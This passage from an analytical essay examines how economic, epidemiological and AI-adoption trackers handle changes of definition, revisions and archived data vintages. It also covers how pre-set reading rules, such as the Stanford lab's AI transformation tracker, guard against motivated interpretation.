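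The officials replied that the rules for paying benefit had not changed and that people available for work were unaffected. But someone who wanted a job and stopped claiming because the test was daunting would have left the count without any change in circumstances, which is what the officials meant by a discontinuity. They said the effect of another ten changes was negligible and gave no estimate.

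Official answers also differed on how many changes there had been. A written answer in Hansard (1986), Parliament's official record, listed five changes with a discernible effect since 1979. In Hansard (1988), a minister said there had been "only two changes" to the method of calculation, a figure that excluded all changes to the benefit rules. The official answer in Hansard (1996) was nine changes.

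To keep the trend readable, the statisticians recalculated the national series back to 1971 after each accepted change, as if the current rules had always applied. They could do this fairly accurately because they had records of the people whom the new rules excluded. They refused to estimate how many people would be claiming under the old rules, because that meant guessing who would have bothered to claim. Their argument is sound, but each recalculation lowered the past figures along with the current ones, so readers could follow the trend but could not learn how many people would have been counted under the 1979 definition. The breaks remained in the figures for parliamentary constituencies.

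The lasting solution was the Labour Force Survey, which does not depend on the benefit system. It asks households directly and uses the International Labour Organisation's definition, under which people are unemployed if they have no job, can start within two weeks and have looked for work in the last four, or are waiting to start a job. The definition has not changed since 1984, although the figure was annual until 1991 and quarterly until early 1998, as Hansard (1999) records. From April 1998 the statistics office published it monthly and gave it more weight, while continuing the claimant count. A government statement in Hansard (1998) stressed that no definition of unemployment would change. Anyone who was suspicious of the switch could compare the two measures over the previous fourteen years.

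A fixed definition did not, however, save the survey from the collapse in its response rate in 2023.

### Three changes of case definition

Epidemiologists face the same problem whenever they revise a case definition, the written criteria for what counts as a case. They have better reasons than most to revise their definitions, because doctors learn more about a disease while cases are still being counted.

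Until the end of 1992, American health departments counted an adult with HIV as an AIDS case mainly when one of 23 listed illnesses appeared. From 1 January 1993, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) added three illnesses to the list (pulmonary tuberculosis, recurrent pneumonia and invasive cervical cancer) and also counted anyone with HIV who had fewer than 200 CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, per microlitre of blood. Reported cases rose from about 49,000 in 1992 to about 103,500 in 1993. About 55,000 of the 1993 cases qualified through the added conditions. About 48,000 met the old definition, slightly fewer than the year before.

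The change had strong scientific grounds. A CD4 count below 200 marks severe damage to the immune system, and doctors were already using it to decide on treatment. Campaigners had also pushed for a broader definition, because the old list omitted illnesses common among women and drug users with HIV, and some benefits depended on an AIDS diagnosis. The CDC had debated the change in public for more than a year and had warned that cases might rise by about three quarters in 1993, but the actual rise was larger.

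Because each report recorded the qualifying condition, analysts could still count cases on the old basis. That count became less reliable over time. Someone reported early because of a low CD4 count might have developed a listed illness a year or two later, and would have been counted in the old series only then. To continue the old trend, the CDC had to estimate when this would have happened.

Hubei, the Chinese province where COVID-19 was first identified, changed how it counted cases with almost no warning. On 13 February 2020 it reported 14,840 new cases for the previous day, up from 1,638 the day before. Of these, 13,332 were "clinically diagnosed", meaning doctors had relied on symptoms and chest scans without a positive laboratory test. Under the old definition there were 1,508 new cases, so the number had fallen slightly. There were good medical reasons for the change, because test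 kits were scarce and often missed infections, and counting these patients got them into hospital sooner. But Beijing replaced the province's Communist Party secretary on the same day, and many observers wondered whether the new leadership wanted its predecessors to be blamed for the bad news.

For a few days the World Health Organization kept laboratory-confirmed cases as its main series and listed clinically diagnosed cases separately, and then it combined them. China dropped the clinical category the following week. Hubei then subtracted 279 earlier cases from its count of new cases and reported 349, but later restored the removed cases and raised the figure to 775. Tim Tsang and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong later estimated that if the broad definition had applied from the start, with enough tests, China would have counted about 232,000 cases by 20 February, compared with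 the official total of about 55,500.

England's definition, by contrast, was too broad. Public Health England counted as a COVID-19 death anyone who had ever tested positive and later died, so the total would include a person who recovered in April and was killed by a car in July. The Oxford-linked researchers Yoon Loke and Carl Heneghan pointed this out in July 2020, and the health secretary ordered a review. On 12 August officials limited the count to deaths within 28 days of a positive test, the rule that Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland already used. The change reduced the United Kingdom's toll from 46,706 to 41,329.

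Some time limit was necessary, and would have become more so as more people recovered. The choice of 28 days was harder to justify, because it excluded patients who died after five weeks in intensive care. Officials therefore added another series for England, which counted deaths within 60 days, plus later deaths if the death certificate mentioned COVID-19. They stopped using the old count, which had no time limit, as the headline figure, but published both totals for the day of the change. The new rule did not affect the statistics offices' count of death certificates, which stood at more than 56,000. With that count available, no one could use the change to argue that the epidemic had been much milder than it was.

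### When to change a definition

A definition that never changes can eventually stop measuring what people care about. If the CDC had kept its old list of illnesses, it would have continued to miss people with severe immune damage. The Census Bureau's old question had a similar problem. METR faces the same choice between keeping and changing a definition whenever it adds harder tasks to its test suite, as do the editors of the AI Incident Database when they decide what counts as an incident.

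If the makers of a tracker can change a definition at any time, they may steer the result, even without intending to. Every definition has faults, and the makers will hear more complaints about the faults that produce unwelcome figures. If they fix only those, the series will drift the way the complainers want. Ramp's criticism of the Census question was correct, but companies had little reason to lobby the Bureau about errors that made adoption look too high, so complaints alone could not show whether such errors existed.

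The new question will also become less useful. As software suppliers build AI into email and spreadsheets, nearly every firm will be able to report using AI in some business function, and the figure will gradually rise towards 100 percent. Economists may then learn more from the narrower question, about AI in the work a firm sells. If the Bureau had kept asking a small part of its sample that question, it would have an unbroken series.

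### Telling a sound change from a motivated one

A sound change to a definition has four features that readers can check. The tracker's publishers announce the change before they know its effect, explain what was wrong with the old definition, publish figures under both definitions for an overlapping period, and give enough information for a reader to recover the old figures.

| Change | Announced before the effect was known | Old and new together | Reader can reverse it |
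|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, October 1982 | Yes, details published in September | New basis calculated back to 1971 | Roughly, from the published effects |
| Britain, March 1986 | Yes, with an estimate | Recalculated series | Roughly, from the published effect |
| AIDS, 1993 | Yes, with a forecast | Yes, from the same case reports | Yes at first, less well later |
| Hubei, February 2020 | No | For a few days | For those days |
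| England, August 2020 | No | Totals for the day of the change | Only in total |
| Census AI question, 2025 | Direction predictable, size unknown | No | No |

The makers gave good reasons in all six cases, so an explanation alone does little to separate sound changes from motivated ones. Advance notice is a better test. In February 1986 the British government said that, starting in March, it would compile the count two weeks later than before, and that this would remove about 55,000 claims that had already ended (later estimated at 50,000). A government that wanted to present the drop as an improvement in the labour market would be unlikely to have published its size two months before the figures appeared.

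A tracker's makers often know how a change in definition will affect the figures, since widening a question can only raise the answer. But they can avoid timing the change in response to the latest result. They could review definitions every second January, regardless of recent figures, and put any changes into effect six months later. They could still make an urgent correction, such as England's, between reviews while continuing the old count alongside the new one.

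The Office of Management and Budget's check for one-sided corrections also works for changes in definitions. Each of Britain's nine changes would pass as reasonable on its own, but eight of the nine reduced the figure, which was grounds for asking who was deciding the rules. If a tracker lists every change with its estimated effect, anyone can run this check.

The Census Bureau can still improve its result by comparing the replies of firms that answered both the old question and the new one, then subtracting the growth expected over a few months. Its 2025–26 sample began in mid-July, and each business is due a questionnaire every twelve weeks, so every panel was asked the old question once before the shutdown and the new one between mid-November and early February. Only the Bureau can make this comparison, because the individual answers are confidential. If it published the gap by sector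 and firm size, outsiders could convert the old series instead of choosing whichever splice suits them.

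## Archives of past versions

In January 2026, official figures showed that US employers had added 584,000 jobs during 2025. On 11 February, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut that to 181,000, Reuters reported. Without an archived copy of the January figures, anyone who cited them that month to argue that AI was probably not destroying many jobs will now seem to have misread the data. A fixed definition would not have prevented this, because the bureau had not changed its definition of a job.

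### The vintage table

Economists arrange vintages in a table with a row for each period and a column for each publication date. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) includes one for the US economy. The excerpt below shows average yearly growth in inflation-adjusted output, in percent.

| Period | Nov 1975 | Nov 1980 | Nov 1985 | Nov 1991 | Nov 1995 | Aug 1999 |
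|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–74 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1975–79 | – | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1980–84 | – | – | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 1985–89 | – | – | – | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1990–94 | – | – | – | – | 2.3 | 1.9 |

Each column is one vintage, and each row shows how the estimate for the same five years changed. The first number in the row is the first figure, and

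revision = later figure − first figure

The growth figure for 1990–94 fell from 2.3 in the 1995 column to 1.9 by August 1999, a revision of −0.4 percentage points. As a result, the 1995 column shows faster growth in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s, and the 1999 column shows slower growth. The figure for 1980–84 fell from 2.2 to 1.9 and then returned to 2.2, so its revision is either −0.3 points or zero, depending on the later date. A quoted revision is therefore ambiguous without both dates.

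Growth estimates for single quarters change much more. Government statisticians first estimated growth in the first quarter of 1977 at an annual rate of 5.2 percent. They raised the estimate to 7.5 percent within three months and to 9.6 percent in late 1980, then cut it to 5.6 percent by early 1986. In 2000 it was 5.0 percent. Some of these changes came from better data, such as tax returns, and others were breaks in the series. The table shows when a figure changed but not why, so an archive also needs to record the reasons.

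### How economists recovered the old figures

When Croushore and Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia began their project in the 1990s, nobody had kept the old vintages together. Interns and research assistants typed them in from decades of printed government reports. The data set has a vintage for every quarter since November 1965, each containing what an analyst could have known in the middle of that quarter. When a figure's publication date was unclear, the team left it out of the vintages until they were sure it had been public. They checked the typing by adding up components, such as spending on goods and on services, and comparing the sums with the published totals. The work had taken seven years by 2000, and they remark that it would have been easy if someone had saved the data along the way.

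The Philadelphia Fed now updates its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* at the end of every month. Users can download the complete history of vintages, or only the first, second and third releases of selected series. The bank has a page for errata and is still asking the public for old figures to fill the gaps.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis launched another archive, *ALFRED*, in 2006. It records the period during which each value was current. For January 1990 it holds an unemployment rate of 5.3 percent, which the government published that February, and the rate of 5.4 percent that replaced it in March 1996. To show the data as of a past date, the software selects the values that were current on that day. Users who don't choose a date get today's figures, since most people want the most accurate account of the past, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED versus ALFRED*.

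The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives the example of September 2017, when two hurricanes had just hit Texas and Florida. The first report showed that employers had cut 33,000 jobs. Later reports showed that they had added as many as 38,000.

An archive also gives partisans more figures to choose from. Two people could quote different official figures for the same month, each from a different vintage. ALFRED preserves plain errors too, including a 300 percent spike in an index of economic policy uncertainty, which its makers corrected the next day. If people cite the vintage date, though, readers can look up the figure and whatever replaced it.

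### News or noise

A well-made first figure can still need a large revision. *News or Noise?* (Mankiw and Shapiro, 1986) asked whether revisions to US gross national product (GNP) were news or noise. A revision is noise if it removes a measurement error from the first figure, such as the effect of an unrepresentative sample. It is news if the first figure was the best forecast possible at the time and the revision reflects data that arrived later.

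An analyst with an archive can distinguish them by regressing each period's revision on its first figure:

revision = a + b × first figure + error

If the revisions are noise, b is negative. An unusually high first figure is probably high partly because of measurement error, so revision will lower it on average. Suppose true growth has a variance of 2 and the independent measurement error has a variance of 1. Then b is −1/(2 + 1) = −1/3, and a first figure three points above average will on average be revised down by one point. If the revisions are news, a and b are both zero, because statisticians who knew of such a pattern would have allowed for it before publishing. In the example, they could have moved each reading a third of the way toward the average.

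Mankiw and Shapiro ran the test on growth from 1976 to 1982, using series with constant definitions so that redefinitions would not count as revisions. The first figures, interest rates and share prices did not predict the revisions, except for a small, routine one in the third month after the quarter. Mankiw and Shapiro concluded that the statisticians had been forecasting efficiently, though a sample of 27 quarters may be too small to reveal a weak pattern.

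An efficient first estimate can still be very inaccurate. Revisions to real GNP growth between the estimate made 15 days after the quarter and the final one had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the early estimate showed no growth, there was an 18 percent chance that the final figure would exceed 2 percent.

Readers could use the same regression to check an AI tracker for motivated revision. If its makers tended to correct high readings and leave low ones alone, b would be negative. But b would also be negative for an honest survey with a small sample, so a negative b would show only that the revisions were predictable. The constant a is more useful when the makers want a particular answer, because it picks up corrections that keep going in one direction, a pattern that American agencies have to investigate. A monthly tracker would need about two years of archived first figures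 to match even Mankiw and Shapiro's small sample.

### Estimates that move when the data do not

Indicators that depend on a statistical model as well as on data can change even if all the data were correct. One example is the output gap, the difference between an economy's output and its estimated trend. Central bankers use it to judge whether the economy is overheating or in a slump.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, used the Philadelphia Fed's vintages to calculate the US output gap for each quarter from 1966 to 1997 as an economist could have done at the time. They applied eight standard methods and compared the results with estimates from the data of early 2000. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. For five of the eight methods, the real-time estimate had the wrong sign in more than 40 percent of quarters,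 showing a slump where later estimates showed overheating, or the reverse.

To find the cause, Orphanides and van Norden made a third set of estimates, using the corrected data of 2000 but cutting the series off at the quarter being estimated. These estimates differed from the original ones only because of corrections to the data, which usually explained the smaller part of the revision. The rest came from later quarters, which changed the estimated trend. For example, the simplest method, a straight trend line, originally put output in the 1975 recession far below trend. Slower growth in the following decades lowered the whole line, and by 2000 the same method put 1975 output roughly on trend.

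The later figures are not final either. One study found that the Federal Reserve's estimates of the output gap became more reliable from the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* repeats the comparison with later vintages, which take account of the global financial crisis, and finds a much smaller improvement, with revisions still as large as the gap itself.

Several AI trackers publish estimates from fitted statistical models. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines AI models' scores on 41 benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch estimates how hard each benchmark is by comparing models that have taken several of them. New results can therefore change the estimated difficulty of an old benchmark, and with it the scores of models released years ago, even if no test results were corrected. METR's time horizons also come from a fitted model, so one mistake in the fitting altered many of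 them. To reproduce old estimates of this kind, an archive has to store the code as well as the data.

### The annual payroll correction

The cut in reported job growth for 2025 came mostly from a correction that the Bureau of Labor Statistics makes every year. Its monthly figures come from a sample of employers. Once a year, it replaces the estimate for March with a nearly complete count from the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it also adjusts the changes in the eleven months before that March and the nine months after, so each correction revises most of two years of figures.

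The last two corrections were large. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) lowered its estimate of jobs in March 2024 by 598,000, or 0.4 percent. The bureau's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) reported a reduction of 862,000, or 0.5 percent, for March 2025. Over the ten years before those two corrections, the average correction in either direction was 0.2 percent. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates the next correction, for March 2026, at −79,000 jobs, with the final figure due in February 2027.

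Even an average correction, 0.2 percent, matters when growth is slow. The series covers about 157 million jobs, so that correction is roughly 300,000 jobs, more than employers added in all of 2025 on the corrected figures. Percentage corrections are usually larger for individual industries than for the total. Economists looking for AI's effects often study a single industry, such as software, where the official trend is most likely to change after they publish.

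In September 2025, a month after President Trump dismissed its commissioner over other revisions, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a preliminary estimate of the 2025 correction, −911,000 jobs, in *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025). It then left the official series unchanged for five months, as it does every year. By Mankiw and Shapiro's standard, the official figures were not efficient forecasts during those months, because anyone could have predicted most of the revision. If the bureau had lowered them sooner, it would have been choosing when to publish bad news. Correcting them in a fixed month avoids that choice, and users who know the calendar can adjust the figures themselves.

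### Backfill in epidemic data

Epidemiologists see revisions every day. Insurers process medical claims slowly, laboratories clear backlogs and health departments correct errors, so the count for a given day may still be changing a month later. These late changes are called backfill.

In April 2020 the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University opened a public database of COVID-19 indicators that stores every version of every value. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* (Reinhart, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Each observation has two dates, the day the events happened and the day Delphi issued the figure. When a late report arrives, the software adds a new row with the same event date and a later issue date, and keeps the old row. A user can request the data as of 28 September 2020, for example, and get what a forecaster would have seen that day. By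 late 2021 the database held more than 170 series from 12 sources. Delphi also tracked revisions to case and death counts from outside groups, many of which kept no convenient record of those revisions.

With these records, the group could measure how much the early figures were later revised. For series based on insurance claims, the median gap between the first and final values was more than 10 percent, and estimates took about 30 days to settle within 5 percent of the final value. In June 2020, the first reports of COVID-like illness among doctors' patients were too high in Arizona and too low in New York, so a single national adjustment would have made one of them worse.

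Official case counts were less predictable. On 16 July 2020, San Antonio, Texas, reported 4,810 cases that a reporting problem had delayed over the previous two weeks, which looked like a sudden surge in the daily series. Delphi's Facebook survey, which asked people whether they knew anyone locally with symptoms, showed no such jump.

California's tracker of unemployment claims has backfill too. If the lab stored the issue date of each figure, it could estimate how large the backfill usually is and tell readers how much to trust the newest month.

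### Forecasts tested on corrected data

People usually test a forecasting method by comparing its forecasts for past dates with what happened. If they use today's corrected figures, they give the method information that nobody had at the time. McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021), in *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, measured the effect for forecasts of COVID-19 cases in 306 American hospital regions in the second half of 2020. They ran the same models on the data as it stood on each forecast date and on the corrected data. The corrected data made the forecasts look up to 10 percent better and changed which model looked best. Two models that used different insurers' claims seemed equally good on the corrected data, but one was clearly better on the data available at the time, because its insurers had revised their early figures less.

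This problem affected a comparison that Aygün and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026. They compared the CDC's combined forecast of COVID-19 hospital admissions for the 2024–25 season with forecasts from a Google system that uses language models to write and improve scientific software. On an accuracy score for forecasts that give a range of outcomes, where lower is better, the system scored 25.9 and the CDC's forecast scored 29.1, an improvement of 11 percent. But the system used data that health departments had since corrected, while the CDC's forecasters had worked in real time.

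In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) obtained the forecasts and sorted them by how much the last available data point later changed. The table gives the system's score divided by the CDC's, so 1.00 means they were equally accurate.

| Later change in the last data point | Share of forecasts | Score relative to the CDC's |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1% | 20% | 1.00 |
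| 1–5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5–10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10–25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

The system had no advantage where the data had hardly been revised, but was 31 percent better where they had been revised by more than a quarter. Of the 1,430 cases, the nine with the largest corrections accounted for a fifth of the total difference. Bracher and Funk conclude that access to corrected data explains virtually all of the gain. Their evidence is strong but indirect, because they sorted existing forecasts and did not rerun the system on the original versions of the data. The weeks with heavy revisions may also have been harder to forecast for other reasons.

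Google's researchers later showed that the method could work by entering a revised version in the 2025–26 season. They submitted forecasts before the results were known, and the system ranked first for all three diseases in the competition. The earlier test could not have shown that the system was good. Anyone who claims to have found an early warning of AI job losses by searching past employment data should expect the same objection, and can answer it only if earlier versions of the data still exist.

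### What an archive should hold

These cases suggest five things that the makers of a tracker should keep in public:

- A dated snapshot of the full series at every release, including the past periods that did not change.
- The raw data, or the most detailed data that confidentiality allows, so that others can look for errors.
- The code that turns the data into the published figures, in the version used for each release.
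- A change log that gives the date, reason and size of each correction or change of method.
- A stable address for each version, which someone can cite and still find years later.

When the makers of trackers redesign their websites and rename the trackers, as Stanford's lab has done, old links stop working or lead to new figures.

The table below compares three AI trackers with two of the archives above. A dash means the overview on the project's page does not mention the item, but the item may exist elsewhere.

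| Project | Old versions | Data | Code | Change log | Address of old versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, time horizons (August 2026) | Version 1.0 beside the current 1.1 | Raw data | Public | Dated entries | One page for both versions |
| California Policy Lab, unemployment claims (October 2026) | Text of the latest and previous updates | Spreadsheet of monthly claims | – | – | One undated address for the spreadsheet |
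| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index (June 2026) | – | – | Public | – | – |
| Philadelphia Fed, economic data | All vintages it has recovered | Full series | – | Page of changes and errata | One download with the full history |
| Reinhart and colleagues, COVID-19 indicators | Every version | Local totals, without individual records | Public | Issue date on every value, but no reason | Request by date |

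Of the AI trackers, METR comes closest to keeping a full archive. It still shows the estimates from its original set of tasks, for models up to November 2025, so a reader can compare them with the current estimates for the same models. The page does not show the version 1.1 figures from before the March 2026 correction. A programmer could probably recover them from METR's public code, since code repositories normally keep earlier versions, but a journalist checking a quoted number could not.

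The California lab's spreadsheet is easier to use, but its web address contains no date, so each release presumably overwrites the one before. Only a reader who saved July's file can measure how much late claims have since changed the July figures. The lab could fix this by adding the month to the file name and leaving old files online. After about two years, anyone could use the archived files to test whether the revisions reflect new information or correct measurement error.

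Epoch's public code lets outsiders check how it calculates the index. To reproduce an old edition, they would also need the benchmark results that Epoch had at the time.

### Web archives as a backstop

If a tracker's makers keep no old versions, a reader may find one in a web archive such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which saves copies of public pages. These copies are useful because the tracker's makers do not control their contents. But the archive saves pages at irregular intervals, so it may miss a figure that was up for only a week, and it may save a page without the spreadsheet linked from it.

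Interactive charts are harder to preserve. When a reader opens the page, a script fetches the numbers, often from another company's server, and a simple copy saves the page without them. A text copy of METR's page from August 2026 has the whole change log, but a blank where the chart gives a model's time horizon. A copy of the California page from October 2026 has only a link to a chart on the site of Tableau, a charting software company. Anyone who follows the link next year will probably see an updated chart. Archiving tools that run the page's scripts can save more, but they still miss values that appear only when a reader clicks on a model or an industry.

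Makers can reduce the problem by printing the main figures in a plain table under the chart and linking to a dated data file. They can also deposit each release in a research repository such as Zenodo, where the Delphi group put the code for its papers. If the makers do neither, outsiders can save the data themselves, as Delphi did with other groups' case counts. A release calendar makes this much easier, because outsiders then know which day to download the file.

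## Rules for reading the numbers, written beforehand

Even when a tracker's makers publish on schedule, keep their definitions and archive every version, people can still wait for the figures and then decide which ones matter. Medical researchers have long faced this problem because a trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure in a trial of a heart drug. If the drug does nothing and researchers test twenty unrelated outcomes at the usual 5 percent level, the chance that at least one looks statistically significant is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Trial registers guard against this by asking researchers to name in advance the primary outcome by which they will judge the treatment.

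Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before the American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. The 25 published later were all registered before publication, and only two (8 percent) showed such a benefit. However, 12 of those 25 found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the data, the success rate might have stayed close to the old one.

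Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. Routine heart care had improved, which makes it harder to show a benefit from an added treatment, and the institute had begun directly helping to design most of the trials. They could rule out tougher comparisons as the cause, since about 60 percent of trials used a placebo in both periods. Their list of trials raises another doubt, because 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so their researchers registered them partway through. Most of the researchers probably did not know the results yet, but they had not declared an outcome on the register before they started.

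Registration also depends on somebody comparing the published report with the register. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published during six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of them (87 percent), the reported outcomes did not match the declared ones. The trials' researchers had reported about three quarters of their primary outcomes correctly, and had added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. Goldacre's team counted only undisclosed changes as mismatches, and did not judge whether those changes made the treatments look better.

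Goldacre's team sent the journals 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", because a trial's planners may choose a poor outcome. They may, but the reporting guidelines already let researchers change an outcome if they disclose it. The *New England Journal of Medicine*, which published none of the letters, answered that any interested reader could make the comparison, which took the team between one and seven hours per trial.

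*Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major mismatch in 76 of 285 trials published in gastroenterology and liver journals. Most often, the researchers had measured the outcome at a different time from the one they registered. A commentator does much the same with a tracker by choosing which months to compare after the figures are out. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 papers did not match the registered ones at all. Only four papers gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

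In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) examined 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 economics journals for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Registering a study in advance made no meaningful difference on its own, because many entries were too vague to constrain the researchers. Studies with a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking. In psychology, *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies reported positive results as often as comparable studies without preregistration, though they had larger samples.

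### How Stanford's tracker reads the economy

A reading rule for a tracker, like a full analysis plan for a trial, sets out beforehand how to interpret the results. Among the AI trackers, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker of economic transformation has the most detailed rule. It starts from a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus asked whether the economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which information technology would make growth keep accelerating. He proposed six tests and concluded that the singularity was not near.

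The lab kept three of the tests. They ask whether productivity growth is rising, whether a rising share of income goes to the owners of capital instead of workers, and whether computers and software make up a rising share of the capital stock. It dropped the other three and published its reasons:

- Nordhaus asked whether capital can easily replace labour. The lab found it hard to keep timely and consistent estimates of this.
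- He expected the amount of capital per unit of output to rise. The lab thinks this ratio may rise early in a transformation and fall later, so its direction is ambiguous.
- He looked for productivity gains that the national accounts miss. Nobody regularly publishes estimates of these, though the lab plans to add its own.

Dropping the capital–output ratio makes sense because, if a rise and a fall can both support the same theory, no value of the ratio can count against it.

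The lab then added measures of output growth, labour productivity, interest rates, energy use and capital's share of income along whole supply chains, which brought the total to twelve. It reads each indicator in the same way:

1. It arranges the indicator so that a rise points towards transformation. It converts shares into log-odds, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), which have no upper or lower limit.
2. It fits a straight trend line to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and estimates how long departures from the trend tend to last.
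3. It uses the fitted model to generate many artificial histories and fits the model again to each, which allows for uncertainty about the trend.
4. From each of these, it simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had fluctuated around its 2010 trend value, with no further rise or fall.
5. It averages the real data over a year and finds where the average falls among the simulated ones.

A value at or below the 20th percentile of the simulations counts as contradictory evidence. The evidence is neutral between the 20th and 80th percentiles, mild from the 80th up to the 95th, and strong at or above the 95th. Any two people with the data and some statistical training could apply this rule and should get nearly the same answer.

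But the lab wrote the rule in 2026, when it could already see how all twelve series had behaved. It fitted the trend only to data up to 2019, which kept recent figures from affecting it, but it chose the indicators, the 2010 level and the cut-offs with the later data available. The launch readings are therefore more like a trial registered halfway through. The rule can be fairly tested only on data that came out afterwards.

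### From takeoff to transformation

When Stanford Digital Economy Lab launched the tracker in June 2026, it called it the Takeoff Tracker and defined takeoff as explosive economic growth driven by AI. In a copy of the page from August, marked as last updated on 1 July, the name is Transformation Tracker. The lab now says it tracks "transformative AI", an economic change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. Its main example is now growth that no longer depends on human labour. The twelve indicators, the method and the cut-offs stayed the same, and one reading changed.

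| Indicator | Nordhaus's test | June | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | – | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in total factor productivity (output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain) | Productivity | Neutral | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | – | Neutral | Neutral |
| Ten-year interest rate after inflation | – | Neutral | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | Capital share | Strong | Strong |
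| Capital's share along the supply chain, electronics | – | Neutral | Neutral |
| Capital's share along the supply chain, highest sector | – | Neutral | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Information capital | Mild | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Information capital | Mild | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business fixed assets | Information capital | Strong | Strong |
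| Growth in energy consumption | – | Neutral | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | – | Mild | Mild |

The counts went from seven neutral, three mild and two strong to six neutral, four mild and two strong. A reader who saved both pages can confirm this change and see that the lab did not move a cut-off to get it.

The reason for the change is harder to determine. The text gives each indicator's category but not its percentile, so interest rates may have moved from the 79th percentile to the 81st or from the 60th to the 90th. Both copies have the same comment beside the indicator, that rates are "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution". New market data probably caused the move, since the lab takes this rate from the prices of inflation-protected government bonds, which change daily. But readers would need the data and code behind each release to rule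 out a change in the calculation.

In June the lab also wrote that it tabulates the readings over time, and warned that the indicators are consistent with takeoff but do not necessarily prove that it is coming. The August page has neither statement. A table of past readings would have shown the interest-rate change to people who had not saved the June page.

The lab renamed the tracker in its records too. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the research note issued at the launch, used "takeoff" throughout. On 10 August the lab reissued the note with the same number, title and readings for May, but replaced "takeoff" with "transformation". The first page has the new date, but the text doesn't explain what changed. Someone who finds only the reissue will think the lab was already measuring transformation in June. The reissued note still defines the target as explosive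 growth, which conflicts with the lab's web page.

The change affects what the readings mean, though the broader name may be better and none of this looks like an attempt to alter the results. For example, capital's share of income along the supply chain would approach 100 percent only if machines could make a product, and everything that goes into it, almost without workers. That is close to the original idea of takeoff. A transformation as large as the Industrial Revolution could happen without that degree of automation, so a neutral reading is weaker evidence against transformation than against takeoff. The lab could have kept its original definition beside the new one and said which indicators bear on each.

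### How many readings would chance produce?

The rule makes it possible to calculate how many readings would be mild or strong if nothing had happened. If an indicator is only fluctuating around its 2010 level, it has a 20 percent chance of landing at or above the 80th percentile. With twelve indicators, the expected number is

12 × 0.20 = 2.4

If the twelve indicators were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 7 percent and the chance of six or more about 2 percent. The tracker had five in June and six in August, so one indicator crossing one cut-off made the result look much less like chance.

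The actual odds are higher because the indicators overlap. Output growth is roughly the sum of labour productivity growth and growth in hours worked, and total factor productivity growth is a component of labour productivity growth. Three indicators measure capital's share of income in different ways. Three others concern information capital, and all three were mild or strong in both months. Electricity makes up a large part of energy use. Correlation leaves the expected number at 2.4 but makes very high and very low totals more common. If the twelve indicators were six pairs that always moved together, the chance of six or more would be about 10 percent.

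No indicator gave a contradictory reading in either month, although on the same assumptions a contradictory reading is as likely as a mild or strong one. If the indicators are independent, the chance of at least five mild or strong readings and no contradictory ones is about 1 percent. But anyone who picks out that combination now is choosing a test after seeing the result, as the trial researchers did with their extra outcomes.

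The lab wrote in both months that it saw "no decisive evidence". It has cut-offs for single indicators but has published none for the twelve together, so readers cannot tell whether eight mild readings or three strong ones would be decisive. It could simulate the twelve series, keeping the links between them, and publish how often each total would occur by chance. It could then state in advance which total would change its verdict and how many months that total would have to last.

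### Rises that began before generative AI

These calculations assume that the indicators would have stayed at their 2010 level without a transformation, but several had been rising for years. Suppose a share has grown by half a percentage point a year since 1997, with a standard deviation of two points around that trend. For simplicity, this example leaves out the conversion to log-odds. If the simulations hold the share at its 2010 level, their 95th percentile is about 3.3 points above that level. The old trend alone would push the share past that threshold by 2017, five years before ChatGPT appeared, and to eight points above the 2010 level by 2026. The tracker would therefore read strong even if generative AI had never existed.

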